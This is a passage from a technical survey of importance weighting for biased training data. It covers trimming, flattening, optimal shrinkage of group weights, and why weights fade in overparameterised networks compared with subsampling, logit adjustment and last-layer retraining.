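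τ is hard to estimate. Two groups give almost no information about how much groups vary, so the method needs many groups or outside knowledge. Chen and colleagues report that the basic version gained most when the weights and the outcome were unrelated, but tended to smooth too much when they were strongly related. A version that fits a smooth curve through the group means protected better against bias but improved precision only moderately. *Bayesian weight trimming for generalized linear regression models* also describes the gains from existing data-driven methods as small.

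Jean-François Beaumont's method, also called weight smoothing, predicts each example's weight from its outcomes and uses the prediction in place of the original weight. If rare examples had weights from 5 to 45 for reasons unrelated to the outcome, each would get roughly their average weight. This removes noise and keeps the part of the weights that corrects bias, if the model for the weights is right.

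Chen and colleagues compared ten estimators in 23 simulated scenarios, with samples of 200 from populations of 20,000. Capping weights at three times their average did well when the outcome was unrelated to the chance of selection, but it was not among the best methods overall. The best were calibrated estimates and models that used a flexible curve to predict the outcome from the chance of selection. The simulations favoured these methods somewhat, because the outcome depended mainly on one variable that was known for the whole population.

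### Clipping and flattening in machine learning

People who train models can also use survey weighting tools. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) present *balance*, a Python package from Meta that offers post-stratification, raking and weights from estimated selection probabilities. They list training on biased data among the reasons to adjust a sample.

Machine-learning researchers usually call trimming "clipping". It replaces each importance weight w with the smaller of w and a constant c, usually without redistributing the excess weight. In the running example, clipping at 10 therefore gives the 28.6% share.

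A fixed constant becomes harder to justify as the dataset grows, because the variance shrinks but the bias does not. Elliott fits a straight line to curved data sampled with unequal probabilities. With 50 examples, the unweighted slope had a lower mean squared error than the weighted one (0.203 against 0.274), but the weighted slope was better with 500 (0.032 against 0.040).

Truncated importance sampling, which Edward Ionides proposed in 2008, deals with this by raising the cap as the sample grows. The cap is the average weight times √n. For 10,000 examples with an average weight of 1, the cap is 100, so the rare group's weight of 25 is unchanged. For 400 examples with the same proportions, the cap is 20, which would trim that weight from 25 to 20, but only eight of the examples would be from the rare group.

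Shimodaira's work on covariate shift uses a gentler method, raising every weight to a power α between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0 gives unweighted training, and setting it to 1 gives full weighting. In the running example, an α of 0.5 turns the weights of 25 and 0.51 into 5 and 0.71, which gives the rare group a 12.5% share and an effective sample size of 6,400 overall. With an α of 0.75, the rare group's share is 27% and the effective sample size is about 2,330.

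With only two groups, clipping and flattening are interchangeable because both just set the rare group's share. For example, an exponent of 0.76 gives the same model as a cap of 10. With more groups, the two methods differ. A cap of 10 reduces weights of 12, 25 and 100 to the same value, while an exponent of 0.5 reduces them to 3.5, 5 and 10, which preserves their order. Flattening also changes moderate weights that weren't causing problems, whereas a cap leaves them unchanged.

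Flattening changes the target too. Multiplying the training frequency p by the flattened weight, (q/p)^α, gives p^(1−α) × q^α, a blend of the two populations. For the earlier pair of bell curves with averages two standard deviations apart, an exponent of 0.5 lowers the design effect from 55 to 2.7, so 10,000 weighted examples are worth about 3,700 unweighted ones instead of 180. But the model then trains for a bell curve halfway between those of the training data and the population it will serve.

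## Finding the weight that minimises error in a finite sample

Capping and flattening both leave the rare group's share of the total weight between its share of the training data and its share of the target population. Most of the usual rules for setting a cap or an exponent ignore how different the groups are and how many parameters the model has. Holstege and colleagues worked out which share gives the lowest expected error for one simple model.

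### A regression with two groups

The model is a linear regression with d input features and one intercept. The features have the same effect on the outcome in both groups, but the groups' true intercepts differ by a fixed gap, so the model's intercept cannot match both. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1 in each group, and the outcome includes noise with variance σ².

Let p now be the share of the total weight that the rare group carries in training. Each rare example has weight p / p_train, and each common example has weight (1 − p) / (1 − p_train). Setting p to p_train gives unweighted training, and setting it to p_target gives full weighting.

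On average, the fitted intercept lands a fraction p of the way from the common group's intercept to the rare group's. Predictions are therefore off by (1 − p) × gap for rare cases and by p × gap for common ones. Averaging the squares over the target population gives the bias term:

[p_target × (1 − p)² + (1 − p_target) × p²] × gap².

Multiplying this out gives two terms. The first, p_target × (1 − p_target) × gap², is the error that remains whichever single intercept is used. The second, (p − p_target)² × gap², is zero only with full weighting.

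The variance term is

σ² × (d + 1) / n × [p² / p_train + (1 − p)² / (1 − p_train)].

With n equally weighted examples, each of the d + 1 coefficients would add about σ² / n to the expected squared error. The expression in square brackets is Kish's design effect. It equals 1 + (p − p_train)² / [p_train × (1 − p_train)], so it is smallest when p equals p_train.

The part of the error that depends on p is thus a sum of two squared distances, one from the target share and one from the training share. The p that minimises such a sum is a weighted average of the two shares:

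p* = (p_target + η × p_train) / (1 + η),

η = σ² × (d + 1) / [n × gap² × p_train × (1 − p_train)].

η is the number of coefficients, d + 1, multiplied by the squared standard error of the estimated difference between the groups' averages and divided by the squared true difference. When η is close to zero, full weighting is best, and when η is very large, nearly equal weights are best. At η = 1, the best share, p*, is halfway between the shares under full weighting and unweighted training. Because the error is a parabola in p centred on p*, full weighting has a lower error than unweighted training when η is below 1 and a higher error when η is above 1.

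### The running example with 50 features

Suppose the model in the running example has 50 features, the noise has variance 1, and the target share is still 50%. The errors below exclude the noise and the part of the bias that would remain with any single intercept.

| Gap between intercepts | η | Best share p* | Weight of a rare example | Error, unweighted | Error, full weighting | Error at p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
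| 1 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 20 | 0.236 | 0.065 | 0.053 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 0.14 | 7.2 | 0.026 | 0.065 | 0.021 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.02 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.065 | 0.005 |

With a gap of 1, full weighting has far lower error than no weighting, and shrinking the weights a little lowers the error further. With a gap of 0.3, full weighting has about two and a half times the error of no weighting, even though the groups differ. The two methods have equal error at a gap of 0.51.

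Most of the noise under full weighting comes from the 50 slopes. They are the same in both groups, so the 9,800 common examples could estimate them well. To correct one intercept, full weighting reduces the precision of the slopes to about what 784 equally weighted examples would give. If the model had only an intercept, the best share at a gap of 1 would be 0.498, which is almost full weighting.

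For a single mean, a cap of 10 without redistribution reduced error only if the gap was below 0.13. For a regression with 51 coefficients, the variance is 51 times as large and the bias is the same, so the limit rises by a factor of √51, to a gap of about 0.95. A cap that would make an estimate of a mean much worse can therefore be sensible for a regression on the same data.

More data move the best share towards the target. With 100,000 examples in the same proportions and a gap of 1, p* is 0.49.

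The formula is a large-sample approximation and slightly understates the variance. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* gives a more general variance formula for weighted regression, with an extra term for the model's systematic errors. Here the single intercept is wrong for both groups, so the outcomes scatter more widely around the fitted line than they would from noise alone. At a gap of 1, allowing for this raises the error of full weighting from 0.065 to about 0.081 and moves the best share from 0.40 to 0.39. At a gap of 0.3, the correction is negligible.

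Using the formula also requires estimating the gap. With 200 rare examples, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.07. If the true gap is 0.3 and the estimate is off by one standard error, the formula gives a share of 0.10 or 0.19 instead of 0.14. Either share raises the error by only about 3%, because the parabola is flat near its lowest point. Full weighting would triple the error, so even a rough estimate of the best share is useful.

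As with the straight line fitted to curved data, adding the missing term would help more than improving the weights. At a gap of 1, the best share leaves an error of 0.30, including the unavoidable misfit of the single intercept. A model with a separate intercept for each group, trained without weights, has an error of about 0.008. The weights matter when the model cannot include that term, for instance because nobody will know a case's group when the model is used.

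### Learning the weights from validation data

Most models have no such formula, so Holstege and colleagues learn the groups' shares instead. Their procedure has an inner level that fits the model for given shares and an outer level that improves the shares.

1. Split the data at random into a training set and a validation set, and start with the shares of the target population.
2. Fit the model to the training set using the current shares.
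3. Compute the loss on the validation set with the full importance weights, so that it estimates the loss in the target population.
4. Work out how this validation loss would change if each group's share rose slightly.
5. Raise the shares that would reduce the loss, lower the others, rescale them to add up to one, and return to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds (100 or 200 in their tests), keep the shares with the lowest validation loss.

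The fourth step is the difficult one because the shares affect the validation loss only through the fitted parameters. Holstege and colleagues avoid refitting the model for every small change, which would be slow, by using the fact that the slope of the weighted training loss is zero at the fitted parameters. A small change in one group's share makes the slope slightly different from zero, and the curvature of the loss determines how far the parameters must move to bring it back to zero. Multiplying that movement by the slope of the validation loss gives the resulting change in validation loss. The calculation involves inverting a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, which is practical for a small model but not for a whole neural network.

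The validation loss uses full weights, so it also has a large design effect. A validation set of 2,000 from the running example would contain about 40 rare cases and have an effective sample size of about 157. The single-number model is an extreme example of what can go wrong. Changing the rare group's share can move its one parameter to any value between the two groups' training averages, so the procedure would normally choose the share that makes the model's prediction equal the weighted average of the validation set. The training data would then have no influence on the result. The danger is smaller when a model has thousands of parameters and only a few group shares to learn.

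Holstege and colleagues tested the procedure on three standard datasets, each with four groups. Waterbirds contains pictures of water and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, and the task is to recognise blond hair, which is rare among the men. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to tell whether they contradict each other; contradictions often contain words such as "never". All four groups had equal shares in the target population. They refitted only the final layer of an already trained network, so the repeated fitting took less compute.

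They added learned weights to five existing methods: full weighting, subsampling the larger groups, averaging several models fitted to such subsamples, group DRO, and Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong. They chose weights to improve average accuracy across the groups for the first three methods and worst-group accuracy for the other two. Of the 15 combinations of method and dataset, 12 improved significantly at the 10% level and 8 at the 5% level. The largest gain was 5.61 points, for Just Train Twice on Waterbirds. Each comparison used just five runs, but chance alone would make only one or two of the 15 results significant at the 10% level.

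Not all of these gains come from a better balance of bias and variance. Just Train Twice normally has one factor for upweighting, chosen from five values, and the new version had a separate weight for each inferred group. Standard group DRO also trains all the model's parameters on the worst-group loss, whereas the new version used that loss only to set the weights. The results for full weighting are easier to interpret, because only the values of the weights changed:

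| | Smallest group in training | Average accuracy across groups, full → learned weights | Worst-group accuracy, full → learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 90.9% → 92.0% | 82.6% → 85.4% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 90.5% → 90.7% | 85.7% → 87.0% |
| MultiNLI | 638 of 50,000 | 84.0% → 84.3% | 72.1% → 76.1% |

Average accuracy rose most on Waterbirds, which has by far the smallest rare group, as the theory predicts. Worst-group accuracy rose by more than average accuracy, even though the procedure did not optimise for it. It did not rise in every case, however. With subsampling on CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell by 4.3 points and average accuracy barely changed.

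The one clear failure was Just Train Twice on CelebA, where learned weights lowered worst-group accuracy by 3.7 points. The search had found worse weights than a grid of five values. Overfitting does not explain the drop, because the learned weights did not improve worst-group accuracy on the validation set either.

Holstege and colleagues repeated the CelebA test for full weighting with smaller fractions of the data. The benefit of learned weights grew as the data shrank, peaked at about 10% of the data, and fell again at 5%. They suggest that the validation set had become too small by then. If it had the same mix as the training data, it would have contained only about eight blond men, and those eight carried a quarter of the validation weight. Learned weights are thus most useful when rare examples are scarce but the validation set still has more than a handful of them.

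Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, went further and learned a separate weight for every example. They hold back part of the training data (10%, for example), train the network on the rest, and refit its last layer to the held-back examples. They adjust the weights of those examples step by step to reduce the worst-group loss on another set, which has group labels. Across four datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 82.5%, compared with 81.5% for refitting the last layer on balanced groups. Their method was well ahead on MultiNLI, level on Waterbirds and 1.3 points behind on CelebA.

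Qiao and colleagues' best models were trained with more weight on the rare groups than in the raw data, but the groups' total weights were not equal. This agrees with the theory, in which equal total weights need not be best, even for the worst group. With so many weights to learn, overfitting to the tuning data is a serious problem, and Qiao and colleagues found that the final model must be chosen on separate data.

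### Choosing one shrinkage setting by cross-validation

Asiaee and Aryan derived a similar trade-off for a broader class of models, those with a smooth, convex loss and a penalty that keeps the parameters from growing too large. Regularised logistic regression is an example. With n₁ rare and n₀ common examples, their bound is

expected excess loss ≤ C_bias × (p − p_target)² + C_var × [p² / n₁ + (1 − p)² / n₀].

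The excess loss is the amount by which the model's loss in the target population exceeds the best achievable. The square bracket is 1 divided by Kish's effective sample size. Minimising the bound gives

p* = (1 − γ) × p_target + γ × p_train,

which is the earlier formula with γ = η / (1 + η). This time

η = 4L² × (1/n₁ + 1/n₀) / G².

L is an upper limit on how fast the loss on one example can change as the parameters change. G corresponds to the gap and measures how differently the two groups' losses respond to a change in the parameters at the best solution for the target population. If G is zero, the same parameters are best for both groups and γ is 1, so training is unweighted.

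These constants are a poor basis for choosing γ in practice. L is a worst-case value, so using it would usually shrink the weights too much. The proof also assumes that the target loss has zero gradient at the optimum for any training share, which is true only when the training share equals the target share. Correcting this step should change the constants but not the general form of the bound.

More practically, Asiaee and Aryan suggest choosing γ by cross-validation. The analyst tries values from 0 (full weighting) to 1 (unweighted training) in steps of 0.1. For each value, the analyst trains on part of the data and computes the loss on the held-out part with full importance weights, then retrains on all the data using the value with the lowest loss. In the 50-feature example, the best γ is 0.21 for a gap of 1 and 0.74 for a gap of 0.3.

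This method has only one number to choose, γ, so it is less likely to overfit than learning a weight for each group or example. It also works for models without usable gradients, such as decision trees. With many groups, however, it applies the same γ to all of them, even though a group that differs greatly from the rest should keep more of its full weight than a group of the same size that hardly differs.

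Asiaee and Aryan tested the method with logistic regression on Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. Women were the rare group, at 1% of the training data, and made up half of the test data. These are the average accuracies over 20 random seeds, with the standard deviation across seeds:

| Training examples | Expected number of women | Effective sample size, full weighting | Unweighted | Full weighting | Shrunken weighting |
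|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 8 | 81.5% ± 1.4 | 80.9% ± 1.6 | 81.4% ± 1.6 |
| 500 | 5 | 20 | 82.1% ± 0.6 | 81.3% ± 2.2 | 82.3% ± 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 40 | 82.3% ± 0.5 | 81.8% ± 1.5 | 82.4% ± 0.5 |

Many of these differences lie within the spread across seeds. Shrunken weighting was only 0.2 points better than no weighting with 500 examples, and 0.1 points worse with 200. With 500 examples it was also one point better than full weighting, which is modest evidence because the difference is about twice the standard error of the 20-run average. The difference in stability is much clearer, with accuracy varying from seed to seed by 2.2 points under full weighting and 0.5 under shrunken weighting.

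It is perhaps surprising that cross-validation worked at all here, because with five women and three folds, each held-out part contained only one or two women, who carried half of its weight. The results suggest that cross-validation mostly avoided the worst choices but did not find the best one precisely.

Weights were more useful on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending. When the rare group made up 10% of the training data and half of the target population, accuracy was 65.2% without weights, 66.5% with full weighting and 66.8% with shrunken weighting. On Adult with 10% women, boosted trees reached 83.5%, 84.0% and 84.2% respectively. In all these tests, shrunken weighting came close to or slightly exceeded the better of no weighting and full weighting. This helps when it isn't clear in advance which of those two will be better, even if the gain over the better one is too small to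 measure reliably.

In a simulation with 2,000 examples, 50 features and groups that followed different rules, the average loss was lowest when the weights gave the rare group a share of 0.30, between its training share of 0.10 and its target share of 0.50. The average loss was 0.542 at that share, 0.551 without weights and 0.556 with full weighting. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation across seeds, which was about 0.04.

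Cross-validation with importance weights is older than this work. In a 2000 paper on covariate shift, Shimodaira chose the exponent for flattening the weights with a formula similar to Akaike's information criterion, which balances a model's fit against its complexity. In 2007 Masashi Sugiyama and colleagues proposed choosing the exponent by cross-validation, with importance weights on the held-out errors. With two groups, choosing the exponent is equivalent to choosing γ.

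*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* compared these methods on US birth records. It trained linear regressions to predict birth weight from 50 to 200 births in 2016 and tested them on births in 2024. Across 1,000 repetitions, the cross-validated exponent had a lower average error than unweighted training, which in turn had a lower average error than full weighting, at all four sample sizes. But the differences were tiny. With 200 births, the mean squared error was about 0.0003 square kilograms higher under full weighting than with the cross-validated exponent, whereas a prediction that is wrong by half a kilogram has a squared error of 0.25.

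The paper's own method did slightly better still. It fits regressions with 11 exponents from 0 to 1 and averages them instead of selecting one. It chooses the mix by measuring how far the averaged predictions for the target population are from those of the fully weighted model and adding a penalty for noise. This requires the inputs of some new cases but not their outcomes. If the regression is correctly specified and the penalty grows with the sample size, the mix moves towards unweighted training.

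### Why the "effective number of samples" is different

A popular scheme for weighting classes has a name that invites confusion with effective sample size. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, start from the idea that new examples of a class become less informative as they increasingly resemble earlier ones. Suppose a class has N distinct prototypes, each new example matches one of them at random, and only new prototypes count. The expected number of prototypes seen after n examples is

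E_n = (1 − βⁿ) / (1 − β), with β = (N − 1) / N.

Each class then gets a weight proportional to 1 / E_n. Setting β to 0 gives every example the same weight, and as β approaches 1, the total weights of the classes become nearly equal. *FOSSIL* (Cha, Lee and colleagues, 2025) still treats this as a standard way to weight classes.

E_n measures redundancy within a class regardless of how the examples are weighted, whereas Kish's effective sample size depends only on the weights. Cui and colleagues point out that their quantity differs from the statistical one, although Holstege and colleagues describe the scheme as weighting by effective sample size.

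The two ideas also move the rare class's share of the total weight in opposite directions as a dataset grows. If the rare and common groups in the running example are classes and β is 0.999, E_n is about 181 for the rare class and 1,000 for the common one. Each rare example then has 5.5 times the weight of a common one, and the rare class has 10% of the total weight. With ten times as much data and the same β, E_n is 865 for the rare class and 1,000 for the common one, and the rare class's share falls to 2.3%, almost the same as without weights. By contrast, the optimal share from the regression formula rises with more data, because the variance that justified shrinking the weights becomes smaller. Anyone using Cui and colleagues' weights to limit noise would therefore have to choose β again whenever the dataset grew, for example by cross-validation.

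## Weighting, discarding and retraining in neural networks

The error formulas in the previous section apply to models that have to compromise between groups. A large neural network is often overparameterised, meaning that it can fit every training example, so there is no compromise for the group weights to change. The group weights still affect how the network learns, but their effect on the final model can fade as training continues.

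### Why the effect of weights fades

Suppose that in the running example the 9,800 common examples belong to one class and the 200 rare ones to another. On a plane, the common examples lie along the vertical line x = −1 and the rare ones along x = 1, with both sets spread evenly above and below the centre. A linear classifier gives each point the score ax + b and predicts the rare class when the score is positive. The score omits height because, by symmetry, its coefficient would stay at zero. The boundary between the two predictions is at x = −b/a.

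The logistic loss, the usual loss for classification, is roughly exp(−m) for a correctly classified example, where m is the size of its score. This loss shrinks as m grows but never reaches zero, so gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters to reduce the loss, keeps increasing m even after every example is classified correctly. After t steps, m in a class with total weight W is about ln(W × t), plus a constant that is the same for both classes.

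In unweighted training, the common class has 49 times the total weight of the rare one, so its scores are larger by ln 49, or 3.9. This difference stays the same while the scores keep growing, so it has less and less effect on the boundary's position:

| Slope a | Boundary, unweighted training | Boundary, full weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | x = 0.39 | x = 0 |
| 10 | x = 0.19 | x = 0 |
| 20 | x = 0.10 | x = 0 |

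Unweighted training at first puts the boundary too close to the rare class, then slowly moves it towards x = 0. The slope grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so reaching a slope of 20 takes about 22,000 times as many steps as reaching a slope of 10.

The line x = 0 is the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples of both classes. It depends only on where the examples lie, so weighting or duplicating them cannot move it. If a few rare examples lay among the common ones, no straight line could separate the classes, so the scores would stop growing and the weights would have a lasting effect.

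### The first experiments

In 2018 Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent takes linear classifiers to the maximum-margin boundary whenever the data are separable. Weighting the examples does not change that boundary. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weights also lose their effect in practical networks. They trained an image network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the number was no longer clearly related to the weights.

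On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted versions of the network also gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting values. The comparison is a little uneven because each weighted version's label was a majority vote among nine networks, which removes some random variation.

The effect took a long time to disappear. Practitioners usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes, but with extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the values passing between layers, preserved part of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) cites this work as evidence that weights have no effect on overparameterised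 models, which overstates what Byrd and Lipton found.

Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples had a lasting effect on the network's predictions, while weighting did not. When they discarded part of one class, the network labelled more test images as the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most later experiments use Waterbirds and CelebA, the two image datasets from the previous section. In both, an irrelevant feature usually predicts the label. Most water birds in Waterbirds appear on water and most land birds on land, and nearly all the blond people in CelebA are women. A model can get most training images right by relying on background or gender, but it will then fail on the exceptions.

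| Waterbirds group | Training images | CelebA group | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 3,498 | Women, not blond | 71,629 |
| Land birds on water | 184 | Men, not blond | 66,874 |
| Water birds on water | 1,057 | Blond women | 22,880 |
| Water birds on land | 56 | Blond men | 1,387 |

The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy across the four groups. Both datasets are still in use. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) calculates a separate weight for each image, and on Waterbirds the two exceptional groups get average weights of 6.32 and 10.19. Giving all four groups the same total weight would require weights of 6.5 and 21.4. The weights also vary within groups. For example, a water bird in front of a mixture of land and water gets more weight than one on open water.

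Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used these datasets to study model size in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They gave every group the same total weight and trained networks of increasing width on CelebA. The smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit all the training images had a lower average error, but their worst-group error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best model that fitted all the training images. The large models classified the exceptional training images correctly but did not learn to classify new ones reliably.

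### Proofs for linear models and very wide networks

Xu, Ye and Ruan proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) that, when the data are separable, weighted gradient descent takes a linear classifier to the same maximum-margin direction as unweighted training. The distance to that direction shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Training converges fastest when the largest weights fall on the examples nearest the boundary. If the data are not separable, the weights also affect the final solution.

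Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the result to regression and to methods that change the weights during training, including group DRO. Their argument is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than examples. With squared-error loss, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters. The weights change only the multiples. If no input is a linear combination of the others, these steps can reach only one set of parameters that fits every label exactly.

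For example, take the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with correct answers 1 and 0. A linear model with parameters (1 − s, −s, s) fits both for any s. Starting from zero, gradient descent can reach only the solution with s = 1/3, however the two examples are weighted. Zhai and colleagues confirmed the result with a linear model and six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Unweighted training, importance weighting and group DRO all ended with the same parameters.

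They also proved that, as the layers of a fully connected network get wider, its predictions after reweighted training approach those after unweighted training. The proof assumes squared-error loss, a small learning rate, unlimited training time, and example weights that settle at positive values. Very wide networks behave almost like linear models because each parameter hardly changes during training, but ordinary networks may not behave this way. For classification without regularisation, the proof covers only linear models. The paper's title is therefore broader than its theorems. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting methods can beat unweighted training on some easier tasks if training stops early, although they cite other studies that found no significant gain in real applications.

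### Stopping early and limiting the parameters

In the two-class example, weights lose their effect because the slope keeps growing. Stopping training when the slope reaches 5 keeps the weighted and unweighted boundaries 0.39 apart. An L2 penalty that holds the slope at 5 would do the same. The effect of a weight then depends on the stopping point or penalty strength, which is unrelated to the target population. Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose that setting, but their experiments do not answer this.

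Zhai and colleagues show that the penalty must be strong enough to make the network fit its training data noticeably worse. Under their assumptions, if a regularised network reaches a training loss of ε, its predictions differ from those of unweighted, unregularised training by at most an amount proportional to √ε. In the six-image experiment, the three methods gave the same model with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, but different models with a coefficient of 10.

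In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain why weights help early in training. They trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart after 40 steps and common digits from rare ones after 150, but it took 183 steps to begin telling the two rare digits apart. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, it had made similar progress on all these distinctions by step 70.

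They reproduced this pattern in a simplified model with squared-error loss, in which each example's features can take any values. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, unweighted training takes about √R times as long to tell two rare classes apart as it does two common ones, or about three times as long for R = 10 and seven times for R = 49. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class frequency make the two times equal, but with enough training the weighted and unweighted models end up the same. The digit experiment was tiny, and its step counts describe accuracy on training images, so they can't be used to decide when to stop training a large network.

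The stopping time and the penalty need tuning together with the weights, on a validation set that represents the target population. Choosing them by average accuracy on the training mix would favour settings that perform poorly on the rare group.

### Showing rare examples more often

Balanced sampling draws training examples so that each group appears equally often on average. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, note that this is equivalent in expectation to weighting. Because networks learn from small batches, the two methods differ in the noise of individual training steps.

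With random batches of 64 from the running example, 27% of batches contain no rare example. The rare group's total weight in a batch averages the intended 32, but its standard deviation is 28. Balanced sampling, which takes half of all draws from the rare group, keeps the average at 32 and reduces the standard deviation to 4. This makes training steadier, but the network trains on each rare example 25 times in every 10,000 draws, which gives it many chances to memorise the example. Balanced sampling also cannot change a maximum-margin boundary, since it adds no new points.

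Balancing classes is different from balancing groups. Hill and colleagues report earlier findings that weighting or upsampling the rarer class could sharply reduce worst-group accuracy on CelebA, and that discarding examples of the larger class could do the same on Waterbirds. Discarding may hurt on Waterbirds because it removes most of an already rare group. Cutting the 3,682 land birds to match the 1,113 water birds leaves only about 56 of the 184 land birds on water.

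### Why discarding data can win

Sagawa and colleagues also tried subsampling by group, discarding images until all four groups were as small as the smallest, which left only 3.4% of CelebA. A large network trained on those images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, well below the 25.6% of the small weighted network trained on all the images. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. With subsampling, larger networks did better on both measures.

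Discarding data reduces precision less than it appears to, because nearly all the variance comes from the rare examples. In the running example, cutting the common group from 9,800 to 2,000 lowers the effective sample size only from 784 to about 727, and cutting it to 200 lowers it to 400. For CelebA with equal group shares, the full training set has an effective sample size of about 20,000, while the subsampled set has 5,548 equally weighted images. Discarding nearly 97% of the images therefore reduces the effective sample size by about 72%.

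That explains why discarding examples can do little harm, but not why it can work better than weighting, which keeps every example. Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how many examples the network has to memorise. Suppose the 9,800 common examples are photographs in which the background matches the animal, the 200 rare ones are exceptions, and the animal's visible features are misleading in 5% of all photographs. A network that relies on the background has to memorise the 200 exceptions, while one that relies on the animal has to memorise 500 photographs. Memorising takes larger parameters, and gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest parameters that fits the data, so the network relies on the background. Discarding common photographs reduces the number that a network relying on the animal has to memorise, whereas weighting changes neither number.

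Simulated data support this account. Sagawa and colleagues weighted the groups equally in a set of 3,000 examples, 90% of which came from the majority groups. The worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. When they made the groups the same size, or replaced the misleading feature with noise, large models no longer did worse than small ones.

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) offer a different explanation, based on the tails of the data, in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* The maximum-margin boundary depends on the most extreme examples of each class, and a larger sample contains more extreme ones. Suppose both classes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −4 for the common class and 4 for the rare one. The highest of 9,800 common values is typically about 3.85 above its centre, while the lowest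 of 200 rare values is only about 2.75 below its own. The maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between these extremes, at 0.55, which is too close to the rare class. It misclassifies about 28 in 100,000 new rare cases, compared with 3 in 100,000 for a boundary at zero.

With equal sample sizes, the extremes are symmetrical and the boundary is at zero on average. The standard deviation of its position across samples rises slightly, from 0.25 to about 0.28. Discarding so much data adds little noise because the boundary depended on only a few extreme examples. If the values were spread evenly between fixed limits, 200 examples would already reach almost to the edges, and discarding would not help. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove both results for linear classifiers on separable data and extend them to groups within classes.

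The two explanations differ on how much to discard:

| Common examples kept | Effective sample size | To memorise, relying on the animal | To memorise, relying on the background | Boundary's shift towards the rare class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,800 | 784 | 500 | 200 | 0.55 |
| 2,000 | 727 | 110 | 200 | 0.34 |
| 200 | 400 | 20 | 200 | 0 |

Keeping 2,000 common examples is enough here if memorisation is the problem, and it reduces precision only slightly. If the tails are the problem, each further cut helps until the groups are equal. Intermediate sizes are therefore worth trying before discarding almost everything.

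Neither explanation is well established for real networks, because both assume that training gets close to the maximum-margin solution. Hill and colleagues found that networks' final layers had not reached that solution even after ten times the usual number of steps. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that the main features in Waterbirds do have tails. But they compared balanced data with unweighted training on all the data and did not test weights, so the gains could come simply from the better balance.

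*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 methods on text from several sources. If one hospital selected clinical notes because they were likely to mention drug abuse, for example, a model can learn to treat that hospital's writing style as a sign of drug abuse. Simple rebalancing, which removes the correlation between source and label from the training data, was also a strong baseline here, even against much more elaborate methods.

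### Changing the loss so that weights last

Another remedy is to require larger scores for the rare class. These methods adjust the logits, the scores a network gives each class before converting them to probabilities. Zhai and colleagues describe two versions with very different long-run effects.

Additive adjustment subtracts a constant c from the rare class's score during training, so the network has to raise that score further. With the approximate loss exp(−m), this multiplies the class's loss by e^c, which is the same as giving the class a weight of e^c. The effect therefore fades as it does with weighting.

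Multiplicative adjustment divides the score by a constant during training. In the two-class example, dividing the rare class's score by 3 makes that score grow to three times the common class's score. The boundary settles at x = −0.5, three times as far from the rare examples as from the common ones, and further training does not undo this. Zhai and colleagues credit Ganesh Kini and colleagues with proving in 2021 that only the multiplicative term changes the solution that training approaches.

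Another option is to use a loss that falls more slowly than an exponential. If the loss falls in proportion to 1/m for large scores, unweighted training in the two-class example eventually puts the boundary at x = 0.57, and full weighting puts it at x = 0. Both the weights and the original imbalance then have a permanent effect. These adjustments can move the boundary, but where it should be depends on how the two classes are spread, so they need tuning on held-out data.

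### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a network usually combines the features from earlier layers into a score for each class. In last-layer retraining, this is the only part that has to learn from balanced data:

1. Train the whole network in the usual way.
2. Fix every layer except the last, and use the network to convert held-out examples into features.
3. Balance the groups among the held-out examples, by discarding or weighting.
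4. Fit a new linear classifier to their features.

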